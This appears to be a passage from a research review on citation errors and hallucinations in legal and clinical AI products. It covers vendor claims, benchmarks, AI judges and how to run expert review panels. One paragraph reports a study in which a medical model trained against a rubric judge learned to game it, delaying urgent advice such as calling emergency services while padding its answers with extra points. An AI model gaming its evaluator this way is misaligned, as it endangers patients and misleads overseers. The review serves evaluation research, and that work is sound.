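Searches often fail in law because similar words can have unrelated meanings. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude". A search may also need legal analysis before it begins. When asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the underlying issue was negligence.

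Westlaw's product more often found a relevant case but misstated what it said. It stated that the Supreme Court, in *Robers v. United States*, had treated collateral as a return of part of a fraudulently obtained loan, when the Court had decided the opposite. In another answer, it stated that a court had recognised players' property rights in a video game, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. A better search engine would do little to prevent such errors.

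Westlaw's product also sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the statement first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw's system had flagged as bad law. If so, a safeguard against citing bad law removed the citation that would have exposed the error. A tester who checks only claims with citations would miss such errors.

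### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw product to nearly zero. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, said its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Magesh and colleagues found that none of the three companies had published clear evidence for these claims.

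The LexisNexis claim could be true if it means only that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a product that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be free of hallucinations. They mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases supposedly decided in 2025, so the claim may have been false even in this narrow sense.

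LexisNexis responded to the first version of the study with a press release, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which emphasised that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. That was correct, but Ask Practical Law AI had far fewer documents to search. Lexis+ AI's lead over the Westlaw product was smaller, at 65% to 42%. LexisNexis later released a second version of Lexis+ AI and said it was promising hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. The user still had to check whether the linked case supported the answer.

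Thomson Reuters responded by giving the researchers access to the Westlaw product. LawNext reported that the product's hallucination rate was nearly twice that of Lexis+ AI.

### Testing the products that replaced them

These versions are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study does not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. In February 2026, Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider* (2026) reported that more than one million professionals had chosen CoCounsel.

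There appears to be no independent test of how often the citations in either successor fail to support the answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still relies on the 17% to 33% range from 2024, and mentions a new court case involving a Westlaw AI tool. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says Westlaw and Lexis AI tools often cite cases for principles the cases do not contain. That matches what Magesh and colleagues found, but one lawyer's experience doesn't establish a rate.

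Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has published the closest thing to a newer test. Its first legal report, in February 2025, tested CoCounsel on tasks such as summarising documents but did not cover legal research. LexisNexis opted out of that report, according to *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI's second report, *VLAIR* on legal research, came out in October 2025. It compared three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI.

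Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and Vals AI collected the responses in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had produced it. Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers who answered the questions scored 69%. These lawyers may have lost marks because their shorter answers sometimes left out points that the reference answers included.

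The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy. The legal products scored 6 points higher on average for sources, which Vals AI attributes to their access to legal databases. ChatGPT, which searched the open web, did better on sources only for questions that needed the latest information. The source score reflects whether citations are relevant and valid, but Vals AI did not report how many citations failed to support a claim.

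Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the Vals AI benchmark and gave no reasons. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that a third large supplier, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise products. Vals AI lets any supplier withdraw before publication, so the published scores may make legal products as a group look better than they are. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer.

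### How a few bad claims spoil many answers

Researchers who build their own systems can see more of what happens inside them. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed eight legal retrieval systems in August 2026, combining two search methods with four language models. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5 ranks them by similarity of meaning. The language models were GPT-4, GPT-5 and two smaller models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B.

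The test used 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Legal experts validated the questions and model answers, though apparently not the labels on individual claims. A claim failed if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. The table shows results for five of the eight systems on the GDPR questions.

| System | Claims per answer | Claims that failed | Answers with at least one failed claim |
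|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| BM25 with GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% |
| E5 with GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| E5 with Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

In the first row, only 1.5% of claims fail, but one answer in five contains an error. The calculation used earlier for whole documents would give about 24% for an answer with 18 claims (1 − 0.985^18). The measured figure is a little lower because some answers contain several failures. Das and colleagues' counts for each answer add up to 51 failed claims in 30 of the 149 answers. Half of those 30 answers had just one failed claim, and a lawyer might have to check 18 claims to find it.

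The first two systems produce the same share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, even though the second system's claims are unsupported twice as often, because its answers are less than half as long. A supplier could therefore lower its share of unsupported claims by adding safe, obvious statements, without making any answer more reliable. It could also lower its share of answers with an unsupported claim by leaving out information. Buyers should ask for both rates and the average number of claims per answer.

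A buyer also cannot judge a system by its model alone, because the retrieval method affects the error rate too. GPT-5 made fewer errors with BM25 than with E5 in both bodies of law, while GPT-4 made fewer with E5. On the civil code, the share of answers with a failed claim ranged from 8.3% for GPT-5 with BM25 to 45.8% for Llama with BM25.

Das and colleagues also report separate rates for contradicted claims, which would be useful because a contradicted claim is worse than an unsupported one. But several of these rates are higher than the rates for all failed claims, which should be impossible. The paper does not explain why, so the rates for contradicted claims are best left aside.

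As a check, Das and colleagues tried six of the systems on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert. They conclude that the overall pattern held, with the GPT systems ahead of Llama. But for BM25 with GPT-5, the share of answers on the civil code with a failed claim rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, the same as for one of the Llama systems. The top system on a published test may therefore not be the best one for a buyer's own questions.

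More of the new questions had false premises, which were rare in the original set. One asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though it has no such requirement. On the new GDPR questions, all six systems did worse when the premise was false than on general research questions. The share of answers with a failed claim ranged from 11.5% for E5 with GPT-4 to 53.9% for BM25 with Llama. On the civil code questions, four of the six did worse when the premise was false.

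Magesh and colleagues had found the reverse, with the highest accuracy on false-premise questions. Their scoring may partly explain this. For these questions alone, they counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that no relevant sources were found. A test of models meant for professionals should include such questions, because a lawyer or doctor who holds a mistaken belief stands to be harmed most by an answer that accepts it.

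### Medical answers and clinical reference products

In medicine, the largest test of whether sources support answers covers general models. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SourceCheckup, a program that splits medical answers into statements and uses a language model to compare each statement with its cited source. The study applied it to seven models, all now old, using 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported. Doctors' assessments supported the program's results.

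Many doctors instead use products built for clinical work, such as OpenEvidence, which answers questions using the medical literature. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search, on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026. Specialists in the relevant field saw two answers to each question, without knowing which tool had produced them, and said which was better.

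The 149 doctors preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria. Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points on accuracy and by 39 points on the quality of its sources. But these preferences do not establish whether its citations support its answers. In the main analysis, the doctors saw the answers without citations, so they had to judge the sources from what the text mentioned. A second group did see the citations, with similar results, but the median comparison took about two minutes, which is too short to read many papers. When two doctors compared the same pair of answers, they agreed on which was easier to verify only slightly more often than chance would predict.

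OpenEvidence also collected the data and ran the survey, although the researchers who analysed the results have no affiliation with the company. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, but less strongly.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in 2026. General models scored higher than OpenEvidence and UpToDate, another clinical reference product, on licensing exam questions, realistic medical conversations and questions from practising doctors. GPT scored 88.0% on the conversations, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical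 AI tools in physician tests*. The study is disputed, and one reviewer in the published *Peer Review File* found fundamental flaws in the first version's design.

Each team took its real-life questions from the kind of product that won in its study. Feng and colleagues used questions put to OpenEvidence, and note that the other study used questions put to a workplace version of ChatGPT. Doctors may well ask the two products different things, but that can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both teams also used HealthBench, OpenAI's public collection of medical conversations, and still found different winners. HealthBench normally scores answers against written criteria, whereas Feng and colleagues asked specialists which answer they preferred. The two teams also tested the products about half a year apart.

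Neither team compared claims with their cited sources. Independent tests of whether the citations in OpenEvidence or UpToDate support their answers are lacking, so a hospital that needs to know how often they do will have to measure it. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, also found a lack of independent evidence on whether such products improve patients' health.

### Whether specialised products do better than general models

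Specialised legal products did better than the general model in 2024, but they had a set of documents to consult and the general model had no search, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their specialised design. Fan and colleagues found that search alone halved the failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5. In a test by Vals AI, the legal products matched ChatGPT with web search on accuracy and had a modest lead in the quality of their sources.

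Das and colleagues found that 20.1% of GPT-4's GDPR answers contained a failed claim, compared with 48.3% of Llama's, when both models used the same documents and search method. This suggests that a specialised product built on a weak model could easily do worse than a strong general model with web search.

The results in medicine conflict, and they are more about accuracy and doctors' preferences than citations. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that specialised legal products tend to cite better sources. It doesn't show that specialised products give more accurate answers, or that professionals can check those answers less carefully. Buyers can judge whether a product is worth its price by comparing it with a current general model with search switched on, using questions from their own work and checking the claims against the sources.

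## Using software and AI judges to check citations first

Expert checking is slow and expensive. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* puts the cost of expert assessment at $5 to $10 per medical answer, so a test of 1,000 answers could cost $10,000, and the team would have to pay again for the next version. Developers and buyers therefore want software to check as much as it can before experts begin. How much software can check depends on whether a fixed rule settles the question or someone has to interpret the source.

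### What a fixed rule can settle

A program can check whether a source exists, whether its identifier leads to the title given, and whether the quoted words appear in the text, but it can't decide by rule whether a source supports a claim or whether an answer left out something important. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, make the same distinction in medicine. A preset rule can check the arithmetic of a dose, but deciding whether a note recorded what mattered in a visit takes interpretation.

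Even a simple lookup needs a rule for what counts as a match. The program that Naser used gives each reference up to 60 points for a similar title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. It treats a score of 80 or more in any of three databases as confirmed, 65 to 79 as probable and anything lower as invented. When Naser rechecked samples with a web search, all 75 confirmed references and 71 of 75 probable ones were real. But a reference with the exact title, the right year and entirely wrong authors would score 80 and pass. The program establishes that a paper exists, but a journal would still need to check the author list separately because models often get it wrong.

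Naser also trained a program to spot invented references from their wording alone. Given one real and one invented reference from a model not used in its training, the program would rate the invented one as more suspicious about 83% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which references to look up first, but not to replace looking them up in a database.

Quotation checks also need to allow for small edits. Lawyers legitimately change a capital letter or put a word in brackets, and a program that requires an exact match will flag these changes as errors.

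### Checking links with urlhealth

Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a free 83-line program that applies the archive check from their study to the links in a model's answer. It first requests the page's status from the website and labels the link live if the page is available. If the site reports that the page does not exist, urlhealth labels the link dead when the Wayback Machine has a saved copy and probably invented when it does not. For any other result, such as a timeout or a block on automated visitors, it labels the link unknown, and a person has to check it.

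Rao and colleagues gave urlhealth to three models with web search and asked them 435 questions written by experts. The models could test their links and revise their answers over several rounds.

| Model | Broken links without urlhealth | Broken links with urlhealth | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79-fold |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6-fold |

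The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably a little too low. Rao and colleagues also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6% for all broken links. About 20% of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude had an unknown status, and the table doesn't count these as broken. When the researchers opened 600 unknown links in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked only to automated visitors. If the rest were broken, they would add about two percentage points to the rates for those two models.

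Some of the improvement may also come from giving fewer links. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question in the researchers' main test and 11 when it had urlhealth. The researchers did not check whether the remaining pages supported the answers, so a model could have replaced a broken link with a working page that was less relevant.

A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, ran urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses persisted through as many as 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were broken. A developer can avoid this problem by having ordinary software delete every flagged link, though this also removes links to some real pages that the archive never saved.

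### A benchmark for tools that check legal citations

Legal citations are harder to check than links because the checker often has to find a particular passage in a long decision. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short legal texts, to measure how well AI checks legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers were likely to be using AI, and put errors into half of them. When they invented a case or mismatched its name, they made the same change throughout the brief so that a checker couldn't find the error by comparing two mentions of the case.

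The other 300 texts are statements by language models about what a real case decided. Liu and colleagues checked each one in Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct. In total, the benchmark contains 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with an error.

The researchers tested five models as agents, which could choose and carry out a series of steps. Each agent could look up a citation in CourtListener, search the web, and open a decision and search inside it. It kept a running list of which citations were correct, wrong or undecided, and had up to 30 steps per excerpt. For comparison, they also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with Claude Opus 4.8 and similar tools.

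On the 390 texts set aside for testing, GPT-5 had the highest recall, finding 84.4% of the errors. Without tools it found 58.2%. The table gives recall by type of error.

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent source | Invented a series of law reports, with random volume and page numbers | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference from different cases | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
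| Wrong page | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | Changed what the case decided, or used a model's false statement about it | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent sources probably overstates its ability. An agent can reject a citation to "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" because no such series exists, but an invented case in a real series would take more work to rule out. GPT-5's result on misrepresented content is more impressive because a database lookup could not have found those errors. But it still missed about one in six of them, and errors of this kind are the most likely to mislead a court.

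Checking was also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, or more than four per citation, and reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of excerpts. More than a third of the errors it missed were in citations it had not finished checking when it reached the limit. It wasted many steps repeating failed searches. The longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000 citations, and checking them all at the same rate would take more than 4,000 steps.

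The agents also had limited access to court decisions. American decisions are in the public domain, but no free service has them all, and many of the page numbers that lawyers cite come from commercial editions. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the poor results on citations with wrong page numbers.

The test texts also included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 more often looked for evidence elsewhere, such as another decision that cited the same case. A firm buying a checking tool should therefore ask which database it searches as well as which model it uses. CourtListener also doesn't record whether a decision is still good law, so a tool that relies on it could approve a citation to an overruled case.

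### Why most warnings would be false in ordinary use

Liu and colleagues summarise each result with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when both are high. GPT-5 scored 55.0%. A buyer who knows only the F1 and the recall can work out the precision by rearranging the formula:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.55 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.55) ≈ 0.41

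In the paper's test, GPT-5's precision was 40.8%, so about three in five of its warnings were false. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had lower recall, at 62.8%, but its precision was 76.1% and its F1 score of 68.8% was the highest.

These precision figures apply only when errors are as common as in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations are wrong. Errors are rarer in ordinary use, so there are more correct citations to flag by mistake. Out of 1,000 citations from the benchmark, about 246 would be wrong, and GPT-5 would flag 208 of them. At 40.8% precision, it would flag 509 citations in total, including 301 of the 754 correct ones, or about 40%. By the same calculation, Claude Code flags about 6% of correct citations.

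Now suppose only 2% of citations are wrong, which is between ChatGPT's best and most recent results in the same researchers' drafting experiment.

| Per 1,000 citations, 20 of them wrong | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 17 | 13 |
| Errors missed | 3 | 7 |
| False warnings | about 390 | about 63 |
| Precision | 4% | 17% |

The figures are approximate because Liu and colleagues count flagged passages, and a tool can wrongly flag one correct citation several times, for example for its name and its page number. The calculation also assumes that each tool flags the same share of correct citations when errors are rare as when they are more common. The mix of errors matters less, since GPT-5's precision would still be only about 5% even if all 20 errors were invented cases and it found every one.

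Either tool could still save time. With GPT-5, a lawyer would check about 410 citations instead of 1,000 and miss three errors. With Claude Code, the lawyer would check about 75 and miss seven. A firm that fears court sanctions might reasonably choose GPT-5 despite its lower F1 score, but a lawyer who has dismissed twenty false warnings in a row may also dismiss a real one.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models will probably do better. But even a checker that found every error and wrongly flagged only 2% of correct citations would issue about one false warning for each real one.

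### What AI judges catch and what they miss

Fixed rules can't settle whether a source supports a claim, so developers increasingly use AI judges for this, which do well on some narrow tasks. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared one with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between patients and an assistant that answers questions about their surgery. The judge and the physicians sorted the exchanges into four categories and agreed on 93.1% of them. In a simpler analysis of whether each response was correct, the judge appears to have caught about 90% of the incorrect ones.

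AI judges can also compare a statement with a supplied document. The SourceCheckup program described earlier does this for medical answers, and doctors' assessments supported its results.

However, a judge that usually agrees with experts can still make serious errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example of 100 notes on which a judge and clinicians agree 90% of the time. The judge passes five unsafe notes and wrongly fails five safe ones. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, it has caught 45 of them, but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none. A buyer should therefore ask how many answers were unsafe and what share of them the judge caught.

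Abou Mrad and colleagues report that AI judges evaluating a decision-support system for children's medicine agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale. But when told to answer only pass or fail, the same judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, so a second judge may repeat the first one's mistakes.

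Omissions are especially hard for AI judges to detect. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges can find errors in a clinical note when they also have the transcript of the consultation. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a verified note and a copy in which one fact was removed, added or altered. A judge that detects the change should give the copy a lower score. A judge that guessed would do so half the time, counting a tie as half.

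The researchers tried eight judge designs. The designs got 79% to 94% of the pairs right when notes had added or altered facts, but 50% to 63%, which is close to guessing, when a fact was missing. Telling a judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes of every kind. The two designs that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of the faulty notes, but they also flagged 32% of the perfect ones.

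Omissions are probably harder for a judge to catch than invented statements because they leave no text to compare with the transcript. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and having software search for a better prompt did not solve the problem. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped. The most sensitive version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the perfect ones.

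The same approach might work for citations. In the earlier example of the appeal deadline, an AI judge could list every condition and exception in the cited rule, then check whether the answer mentions the 60-day limit. Fox and colleagues tested the method only on clinical notes, so a legal supplier would have to show that it works on statutes and judgments. This check would fail if the answer cited a provision that didn't contain the exception.

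### How one instruction changed the count

The wording of an AI judge's instructions can affect its results more than the quality of the text it grades does. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues audited 565 notes that three commercial products had written from the same set of consultations. One AI model flagged possible errors, and a panel of AI judges then decided which were real.

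To measure the effect of the instructions, the researchers had the same model judge 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes twice, with the same evidence and settings. With the strict instruction, which was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to, the model confirmed 9.3%. With the lenient instruction, which was to confirm anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error was 27.8% with the strict instruction and 96.5% with the lenient one.

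The two instructions set different standards, so the lenient result isn't necessarily right. But the strict panel probably missed some real problems. Two clinicians reviewed 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and they judged all 13 genuine. The clinicians also accepted nearly everything else they saw, though, so they may have been lenient.

A strict judge is also more likely to confirm errors that are easy to prove. The panel confirmed 32.2% of possible errors in doses or measurements but only 6.1% of possible omissions. A supplier that reports "confirmed" errors could therefore show very few omissions because it chose a strict standard. Buyers should ask for the judge's full instructions and exact model version along with any error rate, and should not compare two suppliers' rates if either of these differed.

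Many teams haven't compared their judges with experts. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. In 13 of them, no human expert checked the judge, and the others used a median of three experts. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* notes that agreement with experts may depend on the task, model, prompt and criteria, so a judge that works for one product still needs testing on the next.

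### Choosing the version a judge prefers

A judge can do more harm when a team uses it to choose between versions of a product. Suppose version A makes ten errors in 100 answers, of which the judge can detect five. Version B makes 14, of which the judge can detect two. The judge reports five errors for A and two for B, so the team releases B, even though it makes more errors. If the team repeats this over dozens of versions, it keeps removing the errors that the judge detects, while the errors that the judge misses can increase unnoticed.

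Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a program that drafts clinical notes and leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the AI judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, the faulty note gets a good score. When the team keeps the highest-scoring version, or trains the model on the judge's scores, the omission can become more common.

The same could happen with citations. A judge that checks only statements with a citation would give a higher score to a version that leaves its weakest statements uncited. The lawyer would then be less likely to find errors in those statements.

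Experiments provide some evidence for this effect. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, researchers trained a medical model with a judge that added up points for each item in a list of criteria. The model learned to delay the most important instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and 13.1 according to another, but it also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Several of the studies behind this argument are preprints, and the training studies did not measure harm to patients.

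An AI judge can still help a team find promising versions, but the team needs separate evidence before it releases one. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version with the current one on cases that nobody used during development. The assessors should not know which version produced each answer or what score the judge gave it, and the team should set the standard for release in advance. Once the team uses the results to revise the product, those cases are no longer an independent test, and the team needs new ones.

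### What to leave to machines

Software can do most of the work of confirming that sources exist, matching identifiers to titles and finding quotations, if it can search a complete full-text database. Experts then need to review only the items the software can't settle, such as a case missing from the database or a page that blocks automated visitors. A product can run these checks on every answer, which no panel of experts could do.

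AI judges can help experts check whether a source supports a claim by finding the relevant passage and ranking the most doubtful claims first. The evidence does not justify letting them clear claims without an expert. GPT-5 missed about one in six misrepresented cases in short excerpts, and some medical judges passed nearly every unsafe answer. Even an unreliable judge saves time if the expert starts from the passage it found, but the expert also has to check the surrounding pages for exceptions.

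Experts still have to decide what the answer should have contained and which errors could hurt someone. They also have to write the judge's criteria and test the judge against their own decisions, although clinicians sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. They need to review a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, because a team that sends its experts only the flagged answers will not learn how many errors the judge misses.

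## Setting up an expert panel before release

Before recruiting reviewers, an organisation should write down who will use the model, what they will ask it and what help they will have. The hospital in the earlier example might write that ward doctors will ask about drug doses and interactions for adult inpatients, with a pharmacist on call. Without this, the panel can't decide whether a question about a child's dose belongs in the test, and the hospital may later assume that a pass covers the children's ward.

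A public benchmark is a poor substitute for an expert panel. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration warn that developers can tune a model to one set of test questions and make it worse at other tasks.

### Drawing and checking the cases

The best source of cases is a log of real questions, such as one from a trial on a single ward. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool that the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health had built into its patient records. They randomly sampled 1,500 consultations in which clinicians had asked the tool for its fullest advice, keeping the same mix of age groups. A team that picks cases by hand may favour interesting or easy ones, which would make the error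 rate unrepresentative of everyday use.

A team without a log has to write its own cases, and experts should check them before the test. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft medical dilemmas with two reasonable options. One physician approved, edited or rejected each draft, and another approved or rejected it without knowing the first physician's decision. They rejected 60 of the 110 drafts and edited 48% of the 50 they kept. The median edit changed 42% of the words in a vignette. Ordinary drug questions would probably pass review more often, because each of these cases had to contain a genuine conflict of values.

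Some established exam questions are flawed. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) draws on questions from existing medical tests, a sample of which was reviewed by a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers. In 86.5% of 89 reviews, the reviewer judged that the original question had one clearly best answer. A hospital that grades a model against a faulty answer key will mark some correct answers as errors and miss some real errors.

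### Grading how serious an error is

Reviewers need a rubric, a written scoring guide, with separate scores for harm and accuracy. The *Protocol for human evaluation of generative artificial intelligence chatbots in clinical consultations* has one scale for factual consistency and another for harm, with five levels from "severely harmful" to "harmless". *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, which covers Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI, also scores completeness separately. A hospital could adapt these separate scales to citations.

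| Grade | Example in an answer about a drug |
|---|---|
| No error | The guideline exists and recommends the stated dose for this patient |
| Minor | The page number is wrong, but the doctor can still find the passage |
| Moderate | The dose is right, but the reference is fabricated, so the doctor can't confirm it |
| Serious | The guideline is real, but the answer omits its lower dose for kidney disease |

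Without grades, ten wrong page numbers would count for more than nine dangerous doses.

Experts often disagree about severity, however. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a second radiologist agreed with the first on 79.4% of "unsafe" labels but only 59.8% of "high-risk" labels, compared with the 50% agreement expected from coin tosses. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), two physicians graded 80 outputs on a five-grade scale that distinguishes "wrong but low-risk" from "dangerous", and they gave the same grade to 57.

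A trial round can expose unclear wording. For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), coders recorded whether answers about mental health recommended a treatment, advised against it, were neutral or were mixed. Nearly all the disagreement in the first round was between "neutral" and "recommended", so the researchers clarified the distinction. Agreement then rose from 0.57 to 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This small gain may have other causes, since the second round used different answers. The coders reached 0.84 on the simpler question of whether the answer advised against the treatment. A hospital would therefore do well to base its decision on a plain yes-or-no question with worked examples, and use the finer grades to understand the errors.

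### Choosing the reviewers

The panel should include specialists in the subjects the model will cover. A general physician may not know that a kidney patient needs a different dose, and a commercial lawyer may miss a special deadline in immigration law.

There is less evidence than one might expect for matching reviewers to their specialties. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on OpenAI's collection of medical conversations. Physicians were no more or less likely to disagree with colleagues when they graded within their own specialty. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the conversations they graded, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Agreement with colleagues also doesn't show that a physician's grades were accurate.

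Senior reviewers can be more lenient than junior ones. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations*, six specialists and trainees rated older chatbots on 40 clinical scenarios. The specialists were five times as likely as the trainees to call an answer harmless, and a later analysis suggested that they sometimes overlooked inaccurate information. Perhaps they corrected the errors in their heads. A panel can guard against this by including people who resemble the eventual users. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a hospital and a national health agency chose six Rwandan general practitioners with three to five years' experience to represent judgement in frontline care.

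Reviewers also need practice with the rubric, because differences in how they read it can be mistaken for differences between answers. For the AI Consult evaluation, Penda Health's human resources department advertised for reviewers and received 162 applications. Forty-six applicants met the requirements, and Penda hired 30 of them after interviews. The 30 reviewers attended a half-day workshop and scored 30 practice records for which four other physicians had agreed on reference answers.

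A much larger panel worked on SafeMed-R1, a Chinese medical model, but it reviewed training material instead of the finished model's answers. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties checked exam-style questions and worked explanations (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026, *SafeMed-R1*). Only 10% were chief medical officers. The rest were residents, doctors still in specialist training, with 47% of the panel in the first two years of that training and 43% more experienced.

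The physicians started with 362,130 items and kept 311,088, a drop of 14%. This doesn't match Ding and colleagues' report that 81% needed no edits, 16% needed revision and 3% were removed. Every item kept had approval from at least two clinicians, which means nearly 3,900 approvals per physician, or more than 60 a day without a day off. That leaves little time to open sources. On two of the five criteria, about 94% of items received the middle score. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations were weakly structured and incomplete, but hurried reviewers might also have chosen the middle score by default.

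A separate panel of two senior clinicians and a pharmacist rated answers to 30 constructed medication cases without knowing whether SafeMed-R1 or junior residents had written them. The model's answers were about as correct as the residents' and scored higher for medication safety. Nearly half of the physicians who had checked the training material were at the same career stage as those residents. Neither panel checked citations, because SafeMed-R1 does not retrieve sources.

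### Hiding the source and getting two ratings

Reviewers should not know which system wrote an answer, because they may trust a familiar product or resent one that competes with their own work. They should not see an AI judge's score either, since automation bias can move their ratings towards it.

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), an AI system and a human audiologist each completed 58 simulated consultations, and two people rated every consultation. No rater saw the AI and human versions of the same case side by side, and nobody rated their own work. A hospital testing a single product can do something similar by mixing in answers from its pharmacists and giving all the answers the same layout. It would also learn how often the pharmacists make mistakes.

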